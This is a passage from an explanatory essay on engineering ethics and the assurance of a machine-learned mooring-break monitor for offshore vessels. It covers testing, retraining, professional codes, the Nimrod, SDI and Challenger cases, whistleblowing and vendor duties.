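Real breaks are more useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can simulate the same vessel, weather and broken line, then compare the simulated motion with the measurements. If the simulated swing lengthens by 5 per cent and the real one by 2 per cent, they should distrust all the simulated tests, even if the monitor caught the real break. Planned line replacements can also help because the vessel moves with one line fewer while a line is disconnected, although they do not count as trials of real breaks. But crews usually do this work in good weather, so the comparison provides little evidence of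 how accurate the simulator is in storms.

The limits of use also affect the choice of fallback. Suppose the monitor works only up to a certain wave height, and the sea exceeds it 3 per cent of the time, or about 263 hours a year. If 30 per cent of breaks happen in those hours, a monitor that misses 1 per cent of breaks within its limits will fail to give a prompt alarm for almost 31 per cent of all breaks (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3). Displaying "no answer" is far better than displaying "intact", but the crew still needs another way to find a broken line. The crew cannot send down a diver in such seas, so working tension sensors would be a better fallback than inspection.

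An owner also has to keep the fallback switched on. According to Ladkin, the Uber car in the 2018 accident had an automatic braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

### A trial run without authority

Before anyone relies on the monitor, the owner can run it alongside the existing arrangement and record its output without acting on it. The crew should not see the output, or they may start to rely on it.

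This trial is a good way to measure false alarms. If the monitor raises none in a year on one vessel, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below three a year. Showing that it is below one a year would take three years without a false alarm, or one year on three similar vessels. The trial would also show how often the position sensor fails and how much time the vessel spends outside the monitor's limits.

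A trial of a mooring monitor would probably provide no evidence about how often it misses a break. If each vessel has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break, even a two-year trial on ten vessels has a 67 per cent chance of including none. A trial without a break tests the monitor only on intact moorings, so it is not proof of reliability, even if a vendor describes it that way.

### Drift, retraining and withdrawal

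Approval can go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking that the evidence still applies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, argues that any declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it, including periodic revalidation.

Engineers can easily measure some kinds of drift without waiting for a line to break, by comparing the vessel's predicted and measured motion every day. For example, if the crew has added equipment and the monitor underestimates the vessel's mass by 5 per cent, it will predict a swing period about 2.5 per cent too short. This error is half the size of the change caused by losing one line in the ten-line example.

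The engineers can check whether the miss rate is rising by simulating a break each month under the current weather conditions and feeding the resulting motion to a copy of the monitor. The owner might withdraw the monitor if it misses two or more of the 12 test breaks in a year. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would trigger this rule in 0.6 per cent of years. If its miss rate had risen to 20 per cent, it would trigger the rule in 73 per cent of years. But the test detects only problems that appear in the simulator, so the monitor could pass every test and still miss real breaks of another kind.

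Retraining a learned monitor requires a new approval even if the code is unchanged, because changing its parameters is at least as serious as changing a configuration file. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes how the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 with a flawed configuration file. The company had validated its last code release months earlier and treated the new file merely as data.

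After retraining, the engineers should repeat the full set of simulated tests and check that the new version still catches every real break the old one caught. They also need some real events that the developers haven't seen, and these run out quickly. An owner with ten records who releases two for each new version can approve five versions. If the vendor updates the monitor every three months, the owner will use the last two records a year after the first approval.

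The conditions for withdrawing the monitor should include a missed real break, too many missed test breaks, any unapproved change and the loss of the independent fallback. The owner has to decide in advance what the crew will do without the monitor. If the company has already removed the sensors and dismissed the inspection contractor, managers will find it very hard to switch the monitor off, even when one of these conditions is met.

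### Different files for advice, control and safety functions

Shaw argues that the required confidence should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because people are less likely to notice a problem and step in when more is automated. She also warns that successful products tend to be given new responsibilities. The evidence file should therefore state the monitor's role, and approval should lapse if that role changes.

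If the monitor only gives extra warnings, the owner doesn't need a very low miss rate. The file needs a tolerable false-alarm rate, clear limits, a trial run and a commitment to keep the sensors and inspections, all of which are available today. The commitment should also cover informal checks. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had discovered, after moving its monitoring into a central control room, that its operators used to anticipate problems from smells and sounds as they walked around.

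It can be hard to show that an AI system that only gives advice has no safety role. TR 5469 classifies uses of AI on six levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where separation prevents it from affecting the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) proposes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, and assigns it to level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently. This is reasonable if the shutdown is automatic, but if a person must decide to act, a wrong prediction could delay the decision. An advisory mooring monitor would not clearly qualify for level D on a vessel where the crew has to respond to a broken line.

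Some moored vessels use thrusters to reduce the load on their lines. If the monitor could increase thrust whenever it detected a broken line, a false alarm might push the vessel out of position. The file would need a limit on harmful false alarms and tests with the thrusters responding, because thrust changes the motion that the monitor measures. The guidance is weak on such arrangements. Ladkin shows that TR 5469 describes AI as a model that an algorithm consults to produce an output such as a prediction, and that this description does not fit adaptive aircraft controls that send commands directly and receive the results as feedback.

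Engineers can make the problem easier by using simple, conventional software outside the model to limit how much the monitor can change the thrust. If that limit is small and demonstrably safe, the safety claim depends mainly on it. Without it, the monitor would need a very low rate of dangerous failures per hour. Railway requirements are especially strict. For the highest railway safety level, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a tolerable hazard rate below one in 100 million hours for each function, and reports that AI is not currently used where such levels apply.

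If the monitor is the only thing that can trigger the riser valves to close after a line breaks, it is a safety function. The file would then have to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) and meet Havtil's requirement for independence. For SIL 2, it would need at least 299 representative breaks without a miss, a defence of the simulator that produced most of them, and an assessor willing to accept a learned model. The published evidence for mooring monitors falls far short of this, so the monitor should not be deployed in this role today. SIL 1 needs far fewer trials but the same defence of the simulator. If a simple tension alarm can also close the valves, the owner can claim less for the learned monitor and has a better chance of supporting that claim.

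### The Nimrod safety case

A company can use an assurance case to defend a decision it has already made. The best-known warning is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct.

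Haddon-Cave found that the safety case engineers prepared for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 should have identified the danger. Instead, they left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. Ten years without an incident would be equally poor evidence for a mooring monitor.

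Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written as far as possible by the people who use the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind the writers to look for danger. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more systematic remedy, in which the team writing a case searches for defeaters throughout the project and records how it dealt with each one. A different team can also write a countercase to argue that the main claim is false, and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For a mooring monitor, that team might argue that the monitor misses breaks in calm seas when the vessel is half full.

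A countercase would probably have helped with the Nimrod, since a team trying to show that the aircraft could catch fire would have had reason to look for hot surfaces near fuel. But a team that reports to the same manager may learn which objections are unwelcome. Bloomfield and Rushby value competent outside reviewers but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. IEC says the third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on the independence of people who do assurance work. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby said that the usefulness of countercases still needed evaluation, so it would be premature to treat them as proven.

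The owner can also fix the pass mark before seeing any results. Suppose the plan requires the monitor to detect 29 breaks without a miss. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of breaks in the long run would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. The monitor misses one, and managers extend the test to 46 breaks and allow one miss. That test would have been acceptable if they had chosen it at the start. Adding it afterwards as a second chance raises the poor monitor's overall chance of passing to about 7 per cent, and every further extension would raise it more.

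An engineer who opposes the monitor should accept the same discipline. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive conservatism can lead people to reject good systems. If the monitor meets the figures everyone agreed on beforehand, the engineer can still object, but should have to name a specific defeater rather than just ask for a lower miss rate.

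## The professional duty to say no

The evidence supporting a mooring monitor may still have gaps when the owner wants to start using it, and an engineer must then sign the approval or refuse. Those who argue for refusal believe that engineers have a duty not to approve a safety-critical system without adequate grounds, even when signing would be easier and better paid. They distinguish this duty from a mere dislike of machine learning, which an engineer might reasonably set aside for a higher fee.

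### Why approving without grounds is wrong

The crew of a production vessel cannot check whether the developers of its mooring monitor simulated the right rope stiffness, and neither can most managers. An engineer with the right training can, or can at least find out which evidence is missing. The crew, the insurer and the regulator therefore rely on the engineer's approval. By signing, the engineer tells them that a competent person has examined the system and found good reasons to trust it. If that is false, the engineer has misled them, even if no mooring line ever breaks.

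The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, states in clause 1.03 of its *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* that engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe". An engineer who approves software without that belief breaks the rule even if the software turns out to work.

If people judged approvals only by their results, most bad ones would go unnoticed. Suppose an engineer approves a monitor without reading the test report, and the monitor misses half of all breaks. If the yearly chance of a break is 2 per cent, the yearly chance of an undetected one is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The chance of going ten years without an undetected break is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, so about nine in ten engineers who approved such a monitor this carelessly would still look competent a decade later.

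The argument doesn't establish how much evidence is adequate, which depends on what the engineer is approving. An extra alarm needs much less evidence than a replacement for the tension sensors. The argument also assumes that the professional can judge the system. This may not be true of a learned system, because a mooring engineer may know little about neural networks and the data scientist who trained the network may know little about moorings. But an engineer who cannot tell whether a system is safe has enough reason not to approve it, though not enough to declare it dangerous.

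The same duty applies to the existing arrangement. An engineer who rejects the monitor but then approves another year with a third of the tension sensors dead has also signed off without adequate grounds.

Professional refusal differs from conscientious objection. Woodgate and Day's *The Tech We Won't Build* summarises a discussion prompted by Laura Nolan's decision to leave Google in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used the company's AI. People can disagree about military work without either side making a technical mistake. But an engineer who refuses to approve a mooring monitor is making a claim about evidence, which another competent engineer can check.

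### What the codes require

Four professional codes are especially relevant to engineers and software specialists who might work on such a monitor. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) last revised its code in July 2019. The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) sets out the British profession's principles. The other two codes come from IEEE, an international society for electrical and electronic engineers, and ACM (2018), whose code is for everyone who works in computing.

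| Code | Priority of safety | Competence | Reporting danger | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | "Hold paramount" public safety (I.1) | Sign nothing outside one's competence (II.2.b) | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority (II.1.a) | Do not sign plans that breach engineering standards. If the client insists, notify the authorities and withdraw (III.2.b) |
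| Engineering Council | "A leading priority" (principle 2) | Work within one's competence or under competent supervision (principle 3) | Report unsafe practice, inside or outside the workplace (principle 2) | No explicit rule, but proportionate precaution where harm may be serious or irreversible (principle 5) |
| IEEE | "Hold paramount" public safety (part 1) | Be qualified, or fully disclose one's limitations (part 1) | Promptly disclose dangers to the public (part 1) | No explicit rule |
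| ACM | The public good is the "paramount consideration" (preamble) | Disclose any missing expertise (2.6) | Report risks, and consider whistleblowing if leaders do not act (1.2) | Reassess unpredictable risks frequently or do not deploy (2.5) |

NSPE has the clearest rule on refusing to sign, but it depends on "applicable engineering standards", and the standards for learned safety systems are unfinished. NSPE's rules on competence may matter more. Under clause II.2.c, one engineer can sign for a whole project only if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have signed for that part. A mooring engineer could therefore sign for the line calculations and leave the learned model to someone else. If nobody on the project is qualified to sign for the model, no engineer can sign for the whole project.

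Under the Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2017), British engineers had to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". The new version has weaker wording. It calls safety "a leading priority", which seems to leave room for other leading priorities. It does mention AI, and asks engineers to consider its risks fully, as far as is reasonably practicable. But the Engineering Council describes its principles as a help with difficult decisions and says that they are not rules.

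The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing* (2025) is more useful to an engineer who doubts a monitor. For engineers, the Council interprets "risk" as "inadequate quantification and management of risk". On that reading, an engineer could raise a concern because nobody has established the monitor's miss rate, even if it has not yet missed a break.

Of the four, only ACM addresses machine learning in a rule about deployment. Clause 2.5 calls for extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its owners must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The clause allows deployment with reassessment, but the reassessment has to be able to find the problem. If a mooring monitor is the crew's only protection, an owner who reviews only its false alarms has not really met the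 clause, because false alarms do not show whether the miss rate is rising.

### Who can enforce them

A code has more force when an engineer can lose the right to practise by breaking it. US state licensing boards can adopt rules of conduct for engineers and revoke their licences, but many states don't require a licence for engineers who work for industrial companies. In Britain, the Engineering Council can remove engineers from its register, and it warns that they may be legally liable if they fail to act when their professional duty requires it. However, most engineering jobs there don't require registration.

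Most software and data specialists have no professional licence to lose. The US council that writes the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Under clause 4.2 of the ACM code, members can report violations to the society, which may take remedial action. *Responsible Engineering*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Safety*, explains that professional codes usually bind people only within the organisation and carry no civil or criminal penalties. It adds that software companies have long used licence terms to disclaim liability for their products.

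The mooring engineer who approves a monitor may therefore risk their career, while the data scientist who trained it risks little more than membership of a professional society. An operator that relies on professional discipline to keep the monitor safe should check whether anyone who understands the model is subject to that discipline.

### Parnas and the missile-defence software

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called "Star Wars". Two years later the SDI's managers asked David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, to advise them. Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988) that his panel was supposed to recommend research on the computing problems of a space-based defence. Each of its nine members received $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel,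 Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, within weeks of joining. He enclosed eight short essays with his letter, explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software, and published them that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and a battle would be over too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake in the program.

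His most important objection was about testing. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that no one could test the software unless the United States was under attack. In terms of the trial-count formula, the designers would have had no representative trials before the first real demand, and they could not expect a second chance if it failed.

Parnas had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and did not object to military work as such. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he explained that he felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported his testimony to Congress that the country could have no confidence that the software would ever work.

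Some critics thought Parnas had resigned too soon, because the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them. The criticism is fair, because nobody had asked him to certify a finished system, and an engineer can honestly study a problem that may have no solution. His resignation is easier to justify if people would have taken his membership of the panel as a sign that the project was feasible.

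In a letter that did not name Parnas, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1985) accused scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against the project. *Statement on SDI*, a draft in McCarthy's files, suggests that such critics were too ready to believe that computer science supported views they held for other reasons. Parnas's record of defence work makes that explanation less likely in his case. Still, anyone who refuses work on professional grounds should keep the technical claim separate from opinions about whether the project is desirable.

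The panel continued without Parnas and reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, judged that the computers and battle management software were technically feasible. The United States never built the defence Reagan proposed, so events did not show who was right. But Parnas had put his reasons in writing, where other specialists could examine and answer them.

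### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. In July 1985 one of the company's engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

On 27 January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues advised NASA by teleconference to delay the next morning's launch of Challenger because freezing weather was forecast. They did not want to launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, hot gas had got past some of the primary seals. The engineers feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to close the joint in time.

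Their evidence was incomplete. Gas had also leaked on a flight when the seals were at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly could not quantify the extra danger from the cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch, although the engineers had not changed their minds.

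NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so another manager, Joe Kilminster, signed it and faxed it from Utah. The next morning, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove that it was not. Their incomplete evidence was a good reason to wait under the usual burden of proof, but it was not enough to stop the launch once that burden was reversed.

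The shuttle's record could not have settled the question. All 24 earlier missions had returned safely, but by the trial-count formula this rules out only a loss rate above about 12 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence. That weak result applied only to conditions already tried, and no shuttle had launched with seals so cold. An operator makes the same mistake if it has seen a mooring monitor succeed only in rough seas and demands proof that the monitor will fail in calm ones.

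### Five ways to refuse

The operator of a production vessel held by ten mooring lines plans to cancel the annual underwater inspection of the moorings and rely instead on a classifier, a learned program that sorts records of the vessel's motion into "intact" and "broken". The classifier has passed a simulated test, and the engineer responsible for the moorings has to sign off on the change.

The engineer's first concern is that the classifier cannot replace the inspectors' search for corrosion, because it reports breaks but does not prevent them. Suppose cancelling the inspections raises the yearly chance of a break from 2 to 3 per cent. The chance of at least one break in ten years then rises from 18 to 26 per cent, even if the classifier reports every break.

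The engineer can refuse in several ways.

| Form of refusal | What the engineer does | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Declining the work | Turns down the assignment | The engineer lacks the competence or cannot get the test data |
| Approving a narrower use | Accepts the classifier as an extra alarm and keeps the inspections | The system is useful but cannot do the whole job |
| Withholding a signature | Stays on the project but does not approve the change | Important evidence is missing and may still arrive |
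| Escalating | Takes a written objection to more senior people | The manager ignores or overrules the objection |
| Reporting to a regulator | Gives the evidence to an authority such as Havtil or HSE | The company goes ahead and the danger remains |

In this case the engineer should start by offering a narrower approval, for using the system only as an extra warning to the crew, with the inspections kept in place. The approval should lapse if the company reduces the inspections. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, take a similar approach to AI in general. They think it is settled that engineers will use AI, and that the remaining question is under what conditions they can use it constructively.

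If the manager insists on cancelling, the engineer should withhold the signature and list the evidence that would change the decision. Resigning quietly would leave the crew no better informed, and the company could appoint a replacement who might never learn why the first engineer left. NSPE's clause III.2.b avoids this by requiring engineers to notify the proper authorities as well as withdraw.

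The engineer can escalate by following the Engineering Council's whistleblowing guidance, going first to the immediate manager and then to the company's or industry's reporting system. If that fails, the engineer should ask a professional institution or support organisation for advice about going outside the company. The Council also advises against raising the concern on social media and recommends asking another expert to test it. A second expert is especially useful here because a mooring engineer may have misunderstood the classifier. ACM warns in clause 1.2 that misguided reports can do harm.

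UK law does not require people to report internally first. If inspectors found a badly corroded chain last year and the company has cancelled the follow-up with winter approaching, the engineer could reasonably go straight to the regulator. If all the lines looked sound two months ago, there is time to argue inside the company. Confidentiality need not prevent a report, since NSPE and ACM both allow disclosure to the authorities in some circumstances.

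### Whether refusing does any good

A company can usually find someone else to sign. This happened on the night before the Challenger launch, when Kilminster signed after McDonald had refused. Woodgate and Day's group had a similar worry, that a project may go ahead without the input of people who leave it. They thought that talking to colleagues and objecting together might achieve more than leaving. These are good reasons to stay on the project and keep arguing, but they don't justify signing. If engineers signed whenever a less careful colleague would otherwise do it, the crew couldn't take their signatures as evidence that the vessel was safe.

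This objection is harder to answer if the manager offers a bargain. Suppose the manager will inspect every second year if the engineer signs, but will cancel the inspections if a colleague signs instead. The crew would be safer if the engineer accepted. The engineer can state in writing that inspecting every second year is better than never inspecting, without certifying that it is adequate. If the manager will accept only the certificate, the engineer has to choose between misleading the crew and leaving them in greater danger. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences would probably sign. The duty not to mislead is a reason to refuse, and the codes offer little guidance on which should prevail.

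Clients have a right to make many decisions. NSPE requires engineers to act as faithful agents of their clients, and under ACM's clause 2.6 a client can give the work to someone else. If a learned system might miss a $50,000 pump failure, an engineer who has explained the odds should normally let the company decide, because the company bears the loss. But a mooring failure could kill people who had no part in the decision, just as the Challenger astronauts had no part in the teleconference. Even a client with the authority to go ahead has no right to the engineer's approval, because other people will take that approval as the engineer's own judgement.

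Refusal can also protect the engineer more than the public. An engineer might write a memo, file it and do nothing while the inspections end. If a riser later tears, the memo may save the engineer's career, but it will not have helped the crew. Engineers may also be tempted to refuse too often, because people may blame them for a break that an approved monitor missed but will rarely notice one that a rejected monitor would have caught. A refusal made for the crew's sake should therefore reach someone who can act on it and include a plan for detecting broken lines without the monitor.

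The last objection, that one person cannot carry an organisation's duty, is largely right. The Thiokol engineers advised their own managers and NASA's, but their advice did not reach the officials who made the final decision. Under NSPE's clause II.1.a, they would have had to notify another appropriate authority, but they had only one night, and the obvious authority was the client challenging them. The Engineering Council accepts that individual engineers cannot deal with some ethical issues alone. Offshore companies and regulators have several arrangements that give a refusal more force.

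### What gives a refusal force offshore

Under US rules, offshore operators must give everyone on board the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. This stop-work authority suits a worker who sees a damaged sling holding a heavy load, but it is less suited to a cancelled inspection, where the danger grows over several winters and may not be clearly imminent on any particular day. Even in an emergency, people may not use the authority. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, but none of them used it to stop the job before a blowout killed 11 people.

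An operator could make stop-work authority more useful by deciding in advance when problems with the monitor justify using it. For example, anyone on board might be entitled to have the wells shut in if the monitor had produced no result for 24 hours, the sensors were not working and a storm was forecast. A crew member would then only have to point out that these conditions had been met, which is easier than persuading a manager that the vessel is in danger.

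Independent verification can stop a bad change much earlier. In British waters, operators must arrange for independent, competent people to check that safety-critical equipment is suitable and stays in good condition. The moorings of a production vessel would normally count as safety-critical, so the operator should have to explain to the verifier how it will find corrosion after cancelling the inspections. An engineer who has refused to sign can then try to convince a second specialist, who does not report to the same manager. But the operator pays for the verification, and the verifier may know no more about machine learning than the engineer does. The operator could also try to keep the classifier out of the verification by describing it as advisory.

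Worker safety representatives represent the people who would be on board if a line broke. In Norway, an elected representative can halt work that puts life or health in immediate danger if there is no other way to avert it in time, and is not liable for the employer's losses. Like stop-work authority, this power is hard to use against a cancelled inspection because the danger must be immediate. Their right to take part in planning is more useful here because it lets them question the change before it happens. British offshore workers have also elected safety representatives since 1989, the year after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The engineer can help by telling the representatives plainly that the classifier cannot detect corrosion, which is easier to understand than a dispute about confidence levels.

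Engineers also need protection when they report a danger. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers from mistreatment by their employer if they reasonably believe that they are reporting wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. The Engineering Council defines a reasonable belief as a rational conviction based on factual evidence. It might be enough for the engineer in the example to show that the company had ended the inspections and had no other way to find corrosion. The engineer would not have to prove that a line was about to break. The Act also makes gagging clauses void. The legal test for protection depends on whether the worker reports to the employer, a regulator or someone else.

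Some other countries give engineers little or no legal protection. IEEE's members promise not to retaliate against people who report violations of its code, but that promise does not bind employers. After McDonald told the Challenger commission about the teleconference, Thiokol took away much of his responsibility. It put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints only after members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts.

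## Advisers and vendors who sell learned systems

Many of the consultants who recommend a learned monitor for a vessel, and many of the software companies that sell it, never have to sign for its safety. They may be working for other clients by the time a mooring line breaks.

It is hard to say what advisers and vendors are responsible for, because neither the vendor nor the operator knows enough alone to judge whether the monitor is good enough for the job. The vendor knows how its developers trained the monitor, which versions failed and what the simulator left out, while the operator knows how far the vessel can drift before a riser tears. The vendor also earns nothing unless the operator buys, so it has a reason to avoid questions that might end the sale.

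Norwegian rules make the operator responsible for safety, and Havtil holds management ultimately responsible for using AI well. But managers depend on what the vendor tells them. If the vendor does not mention that the monitor performs badly in calm seas, managers can act carefully and still make a bad decision.

A consultant on a fixed fee earns the same whatever they recommend, but may hope to win the installation work afterwards. Clients pay a consultant for independent judgement, which they don't expect from a salesperson. A consultant should therefore disclose any commission from the vendor and any later work that depends on the recommendation.

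### What Havtil found in audits and meetings

Havtil has audited digital technology projects since 2018 and has met several times with the companies that develop and use AI. Lootz and colleagues report that some developers and managers did not know that companies must qualify new technology before using it. Many developers came from other industries, and according to Havtil they often knew little about barriers or the usual ways of assessing risk. Havtil's staff found no requirement for these teams to be competent in risk assessment and no plans to teach them about offshore work.

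Buyers contributed to the problem by often leaving worker safety representatives out of digital projects, even those that would change the organisation significantly. Representatives of the future users sometimes joined late, or talked mainly about normal operation rather than how the system would perform in an accident. Developers also seemed to have little contact with the buyer's safety specialists. So even when some of the buyer's staff understand the hazard, the people who meet the vendor may not.

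Some vendors did not tell buyers when they changed a system, or which data and model version it used. It was sometimes unclear who would maintain the system. An operator who was not told about changes would not know to re-test a mooring monitor after the vendor retrained it.

Lootz and colleagues also met AI developers who understood major accidents well and were keen to qualify their systems before anyone used them. Some developers thought highly of language models that look up company documents before answering, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because an invented answer or a small change of wording could distort safety information.

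Havtil gives no figures for how many projects had these problems. It also chooses its audits by risk, so it may see worse projects than average. Its findings are good evidence that the competence gap exists, but they don't show how common it is.

Research from outside the industry gives mixed support. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) examined papers published between 2015 and 2020. They expected to find far more papers on putting machine learning into safety-critical systems than on whether the results were safe, but their main sample contained 38 and 36 respectively. In six years of papers from a conference on intelligent vehicles, however, they found none on the safety of systems containing machine learning. They concluded that researchers in machine learning and software engineering tended to ignore how machine learning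 affects safety, although this had begun to improve by 2020.

### What a seller owes

The vendor does not know the hazard, so before selling a mooring monitor it should ask what would happen if the monitor missed a break, what else would detect the break, and how long the crew would have to act. If the purchasing manager cannot answer, the vendor should ask to speak to the mooring engineer. It does not have to inspect the vessel or check every answer. An operator that gives false answers takes on most of the responsibility for what follows.

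The vendor knows much more about the tests than the buyer does, so it should state the miss rate and the test conditions. "Over 99 per cent accurate" is not enough. A more useful statement would be: "The monitor missed none of 29 simulated breaks, in waves of two to six metres, with the vessel at least half full. We have not tested it on a real break."

Even that statement can mislead if the vendor tried several versions and reported only the best. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of breaks has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing a 29-break test without a miss. If the vendor trains ten such monitors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

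1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

The buyer would see a perfect score and have no way of knowing that nine other versions had failed. The vendor should therefore say how many versions it tested, and test the chosen one again on new cases.

It should also name the uses the monitor is unfit for. A label such as "advisory" is too vague, because one operator may take it to mean an extra alarm and another a replacement for inspections that still leaves the decision to the crew. "Do not reduce inspections or remove tension sensors because of this monitor" is much harder to misunderstand.

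After the sale, the vendor may be the only party able to see a pattern in the failures. If a line breaks on each vessel about once in 50 years, a vendor with monitors on 50 vessels can expect about one break a year. If the monitors miss breaks on two different vessels, each operator may think its own miss was bad luck, but the vendor has good reason to warn the operators of all 50. The vendor can see the pattern only if operators report breaks to it, so the contract should require them to.

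Finally, the vendor should decline to sell the monitor for a use in which one miss could be catastrophic and the evidence is too weak. As with an engineer's approval, the people who could die had no say in the decision. The vendor therefore shouldn't leave that judgment to the buyer, though many vendors would object that an oil company can judge its own risks.

Another objection is that a vendor that knows little about moorings may refuse by mistake and leave a vessel with only broken sensors. So the vendor should usually refuse only the use it lacks evidence for, not the whole sale. It can offer the monitor as an extra alarm, on condition that the operator keeps the inspections. A competitor may still sell a worse monitor without conditions, but the first vendor will not have told the operator, without evidence, that its monitor could do the job.

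### When an advisory monitor replaces inspections

Suppose a vendor sold its monitor as an advisory tool to an operator that inspected its moorings every year. A year later, during a routine support call, one of the vendor's engineers learns that the operator now inspects them only every five years and cites the monitor as the reason.

By the earlier calculation, the vessel now spends 0.5 per cent of its time with an unnoticed broken line if the monitor misses 10 per cent of breaks. If the miss rate is above 20 per cent, the vessel is less safe than it was before the operator bought the monitor. A simulated test cannot rule out a miss rate that high unless the simulator is realistic.

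The vendor did not cut the inspections, and it labelled the monitor honestly at the time of the sale. But it now knows that the operator is relying on the monitor for something the evidence doesn't support. Renewing the licence without comment would encourage the operator to think the new use is acceptable. The vendor should write to the person responsible for the moorings, not only to the purchasing department, explain what the tests did not cover, and ask for the inspections to resume.

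If the operator refuses, the vendor should keep the monitor running for now, because switching it off would make things worse. With inspections every five years and no monitor, a break would go unnoticed for two and a half years on average, and the vessel would spend 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, or 5 per cent, of its time with a broken line nobody knew about. This is ten times the figure with the monitor running. The vendor should also refuse to supply the monitor for other vessels on the same terms, and tell the regulator if the operator still does nothing.

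The vendor's position is weaker if its brochure promised savings on inspections, because it invited customers to cut inspections. Never having asked is no excuse either, since a vendor could easily avoid learning about cancelled inspections by keeping its support staff away from the subject. Each licence renewal should therefore include a question about inspections and sensors.

### Negligence and limits on liability

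In *The Engineer's Dilemma*, Naser (2025) reviews mostly American cases to assess how courts might treat machine learning in construction. Few cases deal with it directly. The usual test for negligence is what a reasonably prudent engineer would have done. If a maintenance model misses a fault because its training data contained too few unusual cases, an injured person could argue that the engineer should have foreseen this. The engineer could reply that the team had used recognised methods to add such cases. A vendor that knew its mooring monitor performed poorly in calm seas and didn't disclose it would have a much weaker defence.

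Naser distinguishes products from services. A company that sells the same program to many customers may face strict liability, where an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. An engineering firm that adapts a model for its own project is more likely to face a negligence claim. A vendor that calls its tool "highly accurate" while hiding known limitations may also have broken a warranty. In American lawsuits the other side can demand source code and validation studies, so it could well find the failed versions in the earlier example.

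Naser's account is less reliable on whether professionals are liable to people who relied on advice written for someone else. It cites *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, for the view that professionals may be liable to outsiders for foreseeable harm. But the court refused to hold accountants liable to a lender that had relied on their audit if they had merely been careless, partly because such claims could have been almost unlimited.

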